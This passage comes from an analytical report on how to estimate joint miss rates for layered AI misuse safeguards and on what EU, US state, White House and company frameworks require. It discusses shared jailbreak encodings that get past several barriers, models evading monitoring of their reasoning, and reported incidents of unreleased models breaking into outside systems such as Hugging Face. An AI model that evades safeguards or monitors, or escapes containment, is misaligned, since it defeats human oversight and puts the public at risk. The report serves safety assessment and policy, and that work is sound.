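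joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃,

where c is the probability that the common cause defeats all three barriers, and each q is a barrier's miss rate when the cause is absent.

Suppose a tenth of the classifier's misses come from an unusual encoding that also defeats the other two barriers. Then c is a tenth of 2.5 percent, or 25 in 10,000. The remaining miss rates are about 5.8, 2.3 and 19.8 percent, and their product adds less than 3 in 10,000. The total is about 28 in 10,000, nine times the estimate that assumes independence, and more than 90 percent of it comes from the encoding.

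| Share of the classifier's misses that defeat all three | Joint miss rate per 10,000, observed rates | Joint miss rate per 10,000, upper limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 12 |
| 1% | 5 | 17 |
| 5% | 15 | 37 |
| 10% | 28 | 62 |
| 20% | 52 | 112 |
| 100% | 250 | 520 |

A beta factor for unequal barriers is ambiguous unless it is clear which barrier's misses it refers to. A tenth of the misses is 28 in 10,000 for the classifier, 62 for refusal training, and 200 for monitoring. The choice makes no difference when the components are identical, as they usually are in industry.

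The formula also leaves out causes that defeat only some of the barriers. If another tenth of the classifier's misses come from a trick that also beats refusal training but not monitoring, 25 more cases in 10,000 reach monitoring. Monitoring misses about a fifth of them, which adds five in 10,000 to the joint miss rate. This is much less than the 25 from the encoding but more than the independent part.

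### Where industrial beta factors come from

In industry, analysts often get a beta factor from a checklist. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes the checklist in IEC 61508, which has about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, different technology and staff training. The score gives a beta factor of 0.5 to 5 percent for the logic unit, or 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older checklist, from 1987, used weights from expert judgment and could give a beta factor from 0.01 to 30 percent.

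Hauge and colleagues then compared such figures with real failures. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities and asked staff about causes where the notes were unclear. Their beta factors ranged from 11 to 20 percent depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the handbook the industry had been using. They concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

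Even good failure records don't determine a single beta factor. For liquid-level sensors, the team found 54 dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected. Thirteen of them belonged to three common-cause events, one of which disabled nine sensors. The same data give a beta factor of 13, 18 or 24 percent, depending on the estimation method.

Nobody has established a beta factor for AI barriers. Estimating one would require records of many similar barriers failing in comparable conditions, with a cause for each failure. AI developers rarely publish such records, and they replace models and classifiers so often that old failures may be a poor guide to the current version. Attackers make the problem worse because, unlike sand in a pipe, they look for weaknesses that barriers share. A person who finds an encoding that gets past three barriers will keep using it, increasing the share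 of misses that the barriers have in common.

Borrowing a figure from industry would be risky. Two Claude judges that Yang tested as a pair of agent gates often missed the same harmful actions. Fitting the formula to their results gives a beta factor of about 46 percent, more than four times the top of the range in IEC 61508. For one of the judges paired with the pattern-matching rules, the fitted value is zero. These figures include overlap from any source, including cases that are simply hard, so they are not strictly beta factors. But they show that 10 percent could be far too low for one pair and too high for another.

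### What it would take to check the figure directly

The developer could avoid the question of dependence by running the whole stack and counting joint misses. The 3-divided-by-n shortcut, which *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) calls the rule of three, gives the size of such a test. To verify a joint miss rate of 3 in 10,000, the developer needs about 10,000 cases without a joint miss, compared with the 600 cases used to calculate that rate by multiplication.

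A stack with a true joint miss rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce three joint misses on average in this test, and would have only a 5 percent chance of passing by producing none. Even a stack with a third of that miss rate would pass only about 37 percent of the time. To claim 3 in 10,000, a developer would need either a much better stack or a much longer test that tolerates a few misses.

A weaker claim needs far less testing. If the company had run all three barriers on the same 200 cases and found no case that all three missed, the upper limit would be about 150 in 10,000. This is less than a third of the 520 that the separate tests support, and the testers would have needed to prepare only one set of cases instead of three.

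### From a miss rate to harm

The joint miss rate applies to one session, so the yearly harm also depends on the number of attackers, how many sessions each one runs, and what they do with a success.

Suppose 40 people a year make a serious attempt, and each runs 50 sessions from new accounts. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of those who get the procedure goes on to cause a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people. The results below assume that each session is an independent try.

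| Joint miss rate | Chance that one person gets through | People who get through per year | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.6 | 0.06% | 0.6 |
| 28 in 10,000 | 13% | 5 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 250 in 10,000 | 72% | 29 | 3% | 29 |

The gap between good and bad stacks narrows when people keep trying to get through. The highest joint miss rate is 83 times the lowest, but expected deaths differ by a factor of only about 48, because someone who has already got through gains nothing from further successes. Even the lowest yearly chance of a catastrophe is thousands of times higher than the one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

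Treating sessions as independent tries can be badly wrong. Most of the rate of 28 in 10,000, for example, comes from the encoding. If everyone uses the encoding only by chance, each person's chance of getting through in 50 sessions is 13 percent. If one person in 400 knows the encoding and uses it every time, while the others never find it, the average chance is 1.5 percent. If someone publishes the encoding, the chance approaches 100 percent. The joint miss rate in the original test is the same in all three situations, so the developer also has to find out how the misses are distributed among people.

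Skill matters for the same reason. If two of the 40 people are experts who get through in one session out of five, both will almost certainly succeed within 50 sessions. That adds up to two successes a year from the experts alone, more than three times as many as from all 40 people in the first row of the table. But experts may need the model's help less, so the developer should estimate the harm from each group separately.

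*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of breakdown to nine cybercrime scenarios. It separates AI's effects on the chance that an attack succeeds, the number of attacks, and the damage per successful attack. Safeguards mostly affect the first two, by making attempts fail or discouraging people from trying, and do little to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

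### The AI Security Institute's example

Clymer and colleagues, in the misuse safety case that they wrote with the UK AI Security Institute, don't calculate a joint miss rate at all. They estimate how much time the safeguards cost an attacker and then how much harm that delay prevents. The calculation has six steps:

1. The developer sets a limit on expected harm per year. The limit turns a vague risk level, such as "high", into a number.
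2. Threat experts estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year, how much time those novices are willing to invest, how likely they are to succeed without the AI assistant, and how much damage a success would do. An attempt has to last more than two weeks to count.
3. Tests of the model without safeguards show how much faster a novice would progress with its help, and how many harmful requests the novice would make per day.
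4. The red team attacks the model with safeguards, which produces the curves of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer combines the testers' curves into one and extends it beyond the period tested.
5. The developer adds the time spent on evasion to the time the novice would need anyway, and recalculates the chance of success.
6. The developer subtracts the risk without the assistant from the risk with the safeguarded assistant, and compares the difference with the limit.

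The fifth step contains the central equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of harmful requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. p_pre is the chance of success for a given total time without safeguards, and p_post is the chance with them. In this model, the safeguards don't change the value of the answers but make each one take longer to get.

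The yearly risk in each situation is

risk = a × D × average of p(t) over the time t that novices invest,

where a is the number of attempts and D the damage per success. In the published formula for the risk without any assistant, the chance of success has the label for the unsafeguarded assistant. This appears to be a misprint, because the subtraction would otherwise make no sense.

Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year. Half of the novices give up after 20 days and half after 60. Each day invested gives a novice a 0.5 percent chance of success with the unsafeguarded assistant and a 0.05 percent chance without any assistant. The expected number of successes per year is therefore 4 with the unsafeguarded assistant and 0.4 without any assistant.

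Now suppose that getting past the safeguards takes two days for every day of useful answers. An attacker who works for 60 days then gets only 20 days of help and has a 10 percent chance of success. One who works for 20 days gets less than seven days of help and has about a 3 percent chance. With the safeguarded assistant available, there are about 1.3 successes a year, 0.9 more than the 0.4 that would have happened anyway. The safeguards therefore remove about three quarters of the increase that the assistant would cause without them, even though a patient attacker can still get every answer.

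The AI Security Institute's example measures most safeguards together, although the institute describes the method as evaluating components separately and combining the results. Refusal training and both classifiers run at once in the main test, so any overlap between them already affects the testers' times. Only the time lost per ban comes from a separate test. The main test still records when each tester would have been banned, so it would show if a trick that fools the classifiers also avoids bans. The method therefore doesn't rely on the main barriers being independent. However, like other end-to-end tests, it can't show how much each barrier contributes.

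Clymer and colleagues also simulate a year in which the safeguards suddenly fail because someone publishes a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices need time to make use of the answers. A developer who can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. A one-month response would be too slow for harms that take only a few days or a handful of requests.

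Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. One is that the assistant changes only how long the work takes. A novice who could never succeed alone might succeed with an assistant that corrects mistakes. The experts would have to include that effect in p_pre, and the final risk estimate is only as reliable as their guess. But the method requires them to write the guess down, so a reviewer can challenge it.

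### Conservative Bayesian claims

An assessor often has relevant knowledge that doesn't come from counting misses, such as that two barriers use very different methods or that the dependency table shows few shared items. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it after each test. But nobody knows enough to specify a whole distribution, and the details the assessor makes up can affect the answer.

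Researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference for software in systems such as nuclear plants. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the rate is below this value", rather than a full prior distribution. The estimate is then the worst result from any prior that fits those beliefs.

This caution can require much more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how much testing a program needs before an assessor can be 99 percent sure that it will handle its next 46 demands without failure. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. When they keep only three facts about that prior and assume the worst about the rest, the requirement rises to 46,861. If the program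 fails once during testing, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

The approach suits the three-barrier example because the shared part is the main unknown. Suppose, treating the observed miss rates as exact for simplicity, that the assessor is 90 percent sure the joint miss rate is at most 28 in 10,000 and certain it is at most 250 in 10,000. The worst expected rate that fits these beliefs is 0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 250, or about 50 in 10,000. About half of that comes from the assessor's 10 percent doubt, so evidence that reduces the doubt would help more than further work on the other 90 percent.

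Now the company runs all three barriers on the same 200 cases. If no case gets past all three, the worst expected rate falls from 50 to about 30 in 10,000. If one does, it rises to 250. A single miss can raise the rate this much because the assessor specified so little. One prior that fits the stated beliefs puts all 90 percent on a joint miss rate of zero, and a single joint miss rules that out, leaving only the pessimistic 10 percent. Salako and Muhammad found the same effect in software and argue that the method should expose it. The assessor can limit the rise by adding a belief that the evidence supports. If the assessor can also justify a minimum rate of 3 in 10,000, the independent value, one joint miss raises the worst expected rate only to about 38.

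These calculations assume that test cases are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from this assumption can change the conclusion significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests whose results may be related. An AI developer whose test set contains many rewordings of the same attack would need such an extension.

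The method's name can also mislead. It makes conservative assumptions about whatever the assessor leaves unspecified, but it uses the stated beliefs unchanged, so a team that is 90 percent sure of its barriers because it built them will get a figure that only appears cautious.

### Are such numbers falsely precise?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. The worked example is open to this objection because its figure of 3 in 10,000 looks like a measurement, and a board member who sees it on a slide may never learn that it depends on an untested assumption.

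Giving a range doesn't fully answer the objection. The range from 12 to 520 in 10,000 allows for sampling error and overlap, but not for techniques that no tester tried. The later inputs are even more uncertain. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about how many people with a dangerous procedure would cause a catastrophe, and testing the safeguards can't resolve that disagreement.

Still, a decision may not need a precise number. Suppose the company has decided that it will release the model only if the joint miss rate is below some limit:

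- If the limit is 600 in 10,000, the stack passes even if the barriers overlap completely.
- If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the evidence can't support release, because even the independent value is too high.
- If the limit is 100 in 10,000, the answer depends on the overlap. With the upper limits for each barrier, the stack passes only if less than about 18 percent of the classifier's misses defeat all three.

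In the last case, the next step is to run all three barriers on the same cases. Zero joint misses in 300 cases would be enough to support the claim, but if the true joint miss rate is 28 in 10,000, the barriers would pass that test less than half the time. They would pass a 1,000-case test that allows up to four joint misses about 85 percent of the time.

*Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how changes in a model's inputs influence its results. Such an analysis can also show where to focus effort. Halving the miss rate of either monitoring or refusal training, without stopping the encoding from working, lowers the total from 28 in 10,000 to only about 26. Halving the number of cases in which the encoding works lowers it to about 15. The company should therefore work on the encoding first, whatever the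 number of attackers or deaths, within plausible ranges. Dung and Mai argue similarly about research priorities, saying that a technique whose failures differ from the others' is often worth more than one that fails less often but at the same time as the rest.

The most uncertain inputs, the number of attackers and the damage per success, also matter less when the company compares two stacks for the same product. They are roughly the same for both stacks, so they cancel out of the ratio of the two risks. The company can then say with some confidence that one stack carries about half the risk of the other, even if it has little idea whether that risk is one death a year or a hundred. It could not use the same figures to claim that its biology risk is lower than its cybersecurity risk, because the uncertain inputs differ between the two.

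## What laws, official codes and company frameworks require

Measuring a joint miss rate costs money, and the result will usually make a safety case look weaker than multiplying the separate miss rates would. So a company may skip the measurement unless somebody requires it. A reviewer can check whether each applicable law, code or framework requires the company to show how effective each safeguard is, address independence or common causes of failure, test the assembled system, and have an outsider check the work.

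These documents differ in how binding they are. A regulator or court can punish a company that breaches a binding duty. A company can drop a voluntary commitment unless a law makes it enforceable, as California's can. Guidance, such as the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards, recommends good practice but is not binding.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. Most of the detail on how to do this is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. The part relevant to safety cases is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

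Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are mandatory. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI models, expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way.

The Code goes further on the effectiveness of safeguards, which it calls "mitigations", than any of the American texts. Signatories must test them in a depth appropriate to how far the decision to accept the risk "depends on the effectiveness of specific mitigations". The tests must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Signatories must also consider whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted a mitigation, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

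The word "specific" matters for a layered case. In the worked example, the developer multiplied the miss rates of refusal training, an output classifier and account monitoring. The decision then depended on all three barriers, so the developer would have to test each one. A developer who relied only on an end-to-end test could reply that the decision depended on the stack as a whole. This reply is weak if the safety case also claims defense in depth, which an end-to-end test alone can't support.

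The Code has no express requirement that safeguards fail independently or that anyone measure how often they fail together. Its references to independence mostly concern evaluators, experts and oversight bodies. However, several provisions would let a regulator raise the question:

- Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report that describes their mitigations and the limitations of those mitigations. The Code's own example of a limitation is that training on examples of bad behavior can make later bad behavior harder to identify. In other words, one barrier can weaken another.
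- The decision to accept a risk must include a safety margin for uncertainty about how well the mitigations work. With the upper limits from the three-barrier example, the joint miss rate was about 12 in 10,000 if the barriers were independent and 520 if they overlapped completely. A developer who reported 12 would have to explain how the margin covers an overlap that nobody measured.
- Signatories must keep a description of how software components "build or feed into each other" and give it to the AI Office on request. A reviewer could build much of a dependency table from it.
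- After a serious incident, signatories must report the root cause, including any mitigations that failed or that someone got around. Over the years, such reports could supply some of the failure records that nobody yet has for estimating a beta factor for AI barriers.

The Code's broadest provision is probably the duty to assess mitigations with "at least state-of-the-art techniques". The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If testing all the barriers on the same cases becomes the leading method, the AI Office could argue that signatories already have to use it. A company could answer that the published studies of overlap cover small models and AI judges, not the safeguards on a frontier product. It is currently unclear which argument would succeed.

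The Code only partly requires testing of the assembled system, because it applies to models and not to the products built on them. Its introductory principles recognize that system architecture and surrounding software can change how well mitigations work, and evaluations must match how people are expected to use the model. The Model Report must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the model when "fully elicited", meaning after testers have drawn out its full abilities.

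That comparison can show the total effect of the stack, but not which barriers produce it. It may not include a joint miss rate, because the Code accepts qualitative estimates such as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely". One of the Code's examples of sound method is rerunning an evaluation while varying the strength of the mitigations, which is close to a barrier-removal test. But signatories can demonstrate sound method in other ways.

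Outside evaluation is the default. The evaluators must be qualified and must not depend on the company for money or management, and the company must give them adequate access, time and information. A company is exempt if the model is similar to or safer than one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* supports this requirement, as well as the duty to publish summaries of Model Reports, which it describes as a significant improvement on current practice.

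The most useful part for a layered case is access to the version of the model with the fewest mitigations, because evaluators need it to test barriers separately. But the Code doesn't specify how much of the outside evaluators' work must be about safeguards, so a company could have them spend most of their time on dangerous capabilities. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Twenty days would be short for a team that had to test each barrier, attack the assembled stack and then remove barriers in turn.

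### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Besides misuse, the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), so containment and monitoring of the model's own conduct are also relevant.

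Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter. A team of 36 can read a company's table of joint misses and ask hard questions about it, but it could rerun the underlying tests for very few models.

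The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the requests concerned security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the Commission is investigating both companies over the incidents in which their models got into outside systems. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

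Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still being tested. Signatories to the Code commit to managing risk throughout a model's life, including during development. If the exemption applies, that commitment goes further than the Act, and the EU would have no binding rule on containment and monitoring during tests. The known incidents happened during tests in which developers had reduced the safeguards.

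### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The quotation comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of laws and company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

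The Act lists the subjects that a framework must cover and leaves most of the content to the company. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" applying mitigations, reviewing whether they are adequate before release, and using third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks". A developer that tests only the whole stack can comply by describing that approach. The list doesn't include independence between barriers, common causes of failure or a test of the assembled system. When the developer releases a model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the Act doesn't set a minimum.

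The words "comply with" turn a company's own promises into legal duties, which gives the Act more force than the list suggests. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework to run every classifier on a shared set of cases before each release, it has to do so, but if it writes only that it "may" do so, there is nothing to enforce. Unfortunately, this gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague frameworks.

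The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. This is probably the closest California comes to regulating common causes of barrier failure. If a developer publishes a risk estimate that assumes its barriers fail independently, while its own tests show that two of them usually miss the same cases, the estimate could well be misleading. A developer that had never run the barriers on the same cases would be in a better legal position, because the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This provision therefore gives a cautious lawyer an argument against testing whether barriers miss the same cases.

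New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred developers from releasing models that posed such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It now centers on published frameworks and reports. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the Act adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

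New York's law has practically the same implications for a layered safety case as California's. The earlier version of New York's law might have differed on common causes. Under its standard of unreasonable risk, a court could have asked whether a sensible developer would multiply the barriers' miss rates without checking for overlap. A court has much less room to ask that when the developer's duty is to publish and follow a framework.

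### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord calls for four "layers" of controls and audits, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

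1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and companies ensure that models don't access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls operate as intended and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and oversees the repairs.

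Of the four, only the internal controls could stop a harm, so only they are barriers in the sense of a safety case. The other three check the controls, and they can share a weakness. If the internal team, the auditor and the board committee all work from the same test results, all three will miss an error in the choice of test cases.

The accord includes a promise of an outside check on whether safeguards work, which neither state law requires. The promise covers the safeguards in general, not each one, and none of the accord's four points covers safeguards that fail together or a test of the assembled system. An auditor could find that every safeguard operates as intended without learning whether two of them do the same job.

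In December the companies agreed on dates (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

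The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. That could work well if the auditors help shape the standards, but the first audits could also end up checking only whether documents exist. The auditor's contract, which the public never sees, may be the most important text for a layered case, because it will determine whether the auditor can run the barriers or only read about them.

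The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the text allows that Congress might eventually turn the measures into law. A June 2026 executive order, also voluntary, asks companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before release, as The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

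Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act includes this power to block even though it would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the official who grants approval would in effect decide what evidence about safeguards is enough. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms that their models cause to third parties. Evaluators with that access could themselves measure how often several safeguards miss the same problem, and liability would give companies a financial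 reason to look for these shared failures before an accident. These effects would depend on the final text and the regulator's rules.

### What OpenAI has committed to

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. None of the nine elements covers whether safeguards fail together.

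OpenAI has two frameworks and wrote one of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy regulators. It serves as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. Its exact wording matters because California can hold the company to it.

The framework commits OpenAI to evaluations that "assess the effectiveness of our safeguards and mitigations". If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, the company will not deploy the model without further mitigations. The framework doesn't require a separate result for each safeguard, a test of all the safeguards together, or any analysis of shared failures. Under the framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so California would have little to enforce on this point. In Europe, the Code's stronger requirement still applies.

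OpenAI is firmer about information security. The same framework lists outside audits, certification and penetration testing among the ways the company validates its security controls. This may be partly because these are mature fields with established auditors, and nobody offers an equivalent certificate for a biology classifier.

In the framework, a model reaches the second risk tier for loss of control if it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. This ability would be a common cause of failure, because it would undermine both the monitoring barrier and the tests that support the claims for alignment training. The framework treats it as a level of capability and doesn't specify how much credit a safety case may still give to monitoring once a model reaches that level.

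OpenAI's other document, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the company's own approach, which can go beyond the law. Version 2 requires "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before OpenAI deploys a model with high capability in a dangerous area. For critical-level models, it also requires safeguards during development. Staff write reports on how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. Outsiders stress-test the safeguards if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and if good testers are available.

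On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fit the systems it was building. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company did so because it had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. A safety case that cites the framework should therefore specify the version.

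Constantin also reports that, according to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. This points to a common cause of failure built into most company frameworks. Nine of the twelve that METR compared use capability thresholds, and a typical framework adds safeguards as a model crosses them, so one underestimate of a model's capabilities can leave several safeguards missing at once. A dependency table for a company that works this way needs a column for the capability estimate.

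OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs are also voluntary.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once came closer than the other frameworks to describing how layers should relate to each other. Version 2.2 called for a series of layers, "each designed to catch misuse attempts that might pass through previous barriers". A developer could test that by measuring conditional miss rates, or how often each layer misses the attempts that got past earlier ones. The policy made catching those attempts a design aim but didn't require the measurement.

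In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3 of the policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds published safety goals and regular risk reports. The reports are supposed to explain how the model's capabilities, the threats and the active safeguards fit together. Outside reviewers examine them only in some circumstances.

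Risk reports are a natural place for a joint miss rate, and a company that explains how its safeguards fit together will find it hard to avoid discussing their overlap. But a bad measurement now has a less certain consequence than it did under Anthropic's older policy, which stated in advance that inadequate safeguards could force the company to stop. It therefore matters more who reads the report and what they can do about it.

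Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly requires a safety case. Version 3.0, from September 2025, defines critical capability levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level for misuse, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case for them, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate. The framework does not specify how to combine evidence about several safeguards, and it makes outside involvement optional.

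A safety case that assumed its barriers fail independently could therefore pass under Google DeepMind's rules if the internal reviewers accepted the assumption, or be rejected if they knew to question it. The quality of the review depends on the reviewers, as it does at the other two companies.

### Should the law prescribe how to measure?

The best argument for prescribing a method now is that the error from treating barriers as independent is large and its direction is usually known. In Yang's study of safeguards for AI agents, two AI judges missed the same harmful actions about five times as often as predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. Finding this out required only a set of labeled cases and a record of each judge's verdicts. The chemical industry made rules about which protections a plant may count separately before it had a complete theory of dependence.

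Companies also have little reason to be the first to publish a joint miss rate. A developer that reports a joint rate of 3 percent will look worse than a competitor that multiplies two separate rates and reports 0.6 percent, even if their barriers are identical. If companies may choose their own scoring rules, readers can't compare their figures. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5's miss rate was seven times as high when escalations to a human counted as misses instead of catches. A common rule for measuring and scoring would remove both problems.

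One argument for leaving test methods open is that results vary widely from one attack to another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards, the guard model cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74 to 3 percent, but cut another's only from 22 to 19 percent. A regulator who had made the first attack the official test would have approved a safeguard that did little against the second. Companies would also tune their barriers to an official test, as they do with benchmarks, while attackers could use other methods.

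An official number can be worse than no number. The handbook that Norwegian oil and gas operators used turned out to understate common-cause failures, even though it covered valves and sensors, which change slowly. A standard beta factor for AI classifiers could be out of date within months, and developers would still be legally required to use it. Critics raised a similar objection to the fixed design rules that came before safety cases.

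The EU Code deliberately takes the open approach. This is meant to allow for changes in the best methods and to give credit to companies that achieve equal or better safety by other means. But a company can describe almost any reasonable procedure as appropriate, and a small regulator then has to argue about each one.

These objections are strong against an official test set, formula or pass mark, but much weaker against a duty to record and disclose. A law could require a developer who takes credit for several barriers to run them all on the same cases and report how many cases got past each combination, with the upper limit on the joint miss rate. The report would also give the false refusal rate, the versions tested and the treatment of escalations, and identify any step that assumes independence. The developer could still choose the cases and argue for any method of combining the results.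 If researchers later found a better score, they could calculate it from the same counts.

Such a rule would have limits. A developer could choose easy cases, so an outside evaluator should contribute some. Shared test cases also don't reveal a misconfigured environment or a model that behaves differently under test. Finding those problems requires deliberate fault tests, which are too new to standardize. Attackers might learn from detailed counts where a stack is weak, so the regulator or auditor should get the full table and the public only a summary. The rule should also expire or come up for review. The experts who drafted the EU Code suggested reviewing it about every two years, which seems a long time for this subject.

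### What the texts demand and what they leave out

The table gives the answers for each text. "Describe" means that the company must explain its approach but can choose what the approach is.

| Text | Force | Effectiveness of each safeguard | Independence or common causes | Test of the assembled system | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Yes, as far as the decision relies on it | No express duty | Partly, by comparing risk with and without mitigations | Yes, with two exceptions |
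| California, SB 53 | Binding | Describe | No | No | Describe, and disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Describe | No | No | Describe |
| White House accord | Voluntary | For the controls in general | No | No | Yes, with no date for finishing |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Enforceable through SB 53 | In general terms | No | Not specified | Optional |
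| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Voluntary, rewrite announced | In general terms | No | Not specified | If OpenAI considers it warranted |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Voluntary | In general terms | No express duty | Not specified | In some circumstances |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Voluntary | Through a safety case | No express duty | Not specified | Optional |

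Binding law requires providers in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risk, and large developers in California to publish a framework, follow it and not mislead people about it. The EU Code also calls for testing the safeguards that a decision relies on and, in most cases, using an outside evaluator. No text in the table explicitly requires a joint miss rate, a dependency table or a barrier-removal test. A developer could probably comply with all eight texts without ever running two barriers on the same case, unless the AI Office decides that the state of the art already includes such measurements.

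## Reviewing the case and keeping it current

No law or framework expressly requires a joint miss rate, so the person who accepts or rejects the safety case, such as an executive with a veto, a board member or an outside auditor, usually has to ask for one. They also need the claims laid out separately so they can tell which part of the conclusion fails if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

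### Arranging the claims

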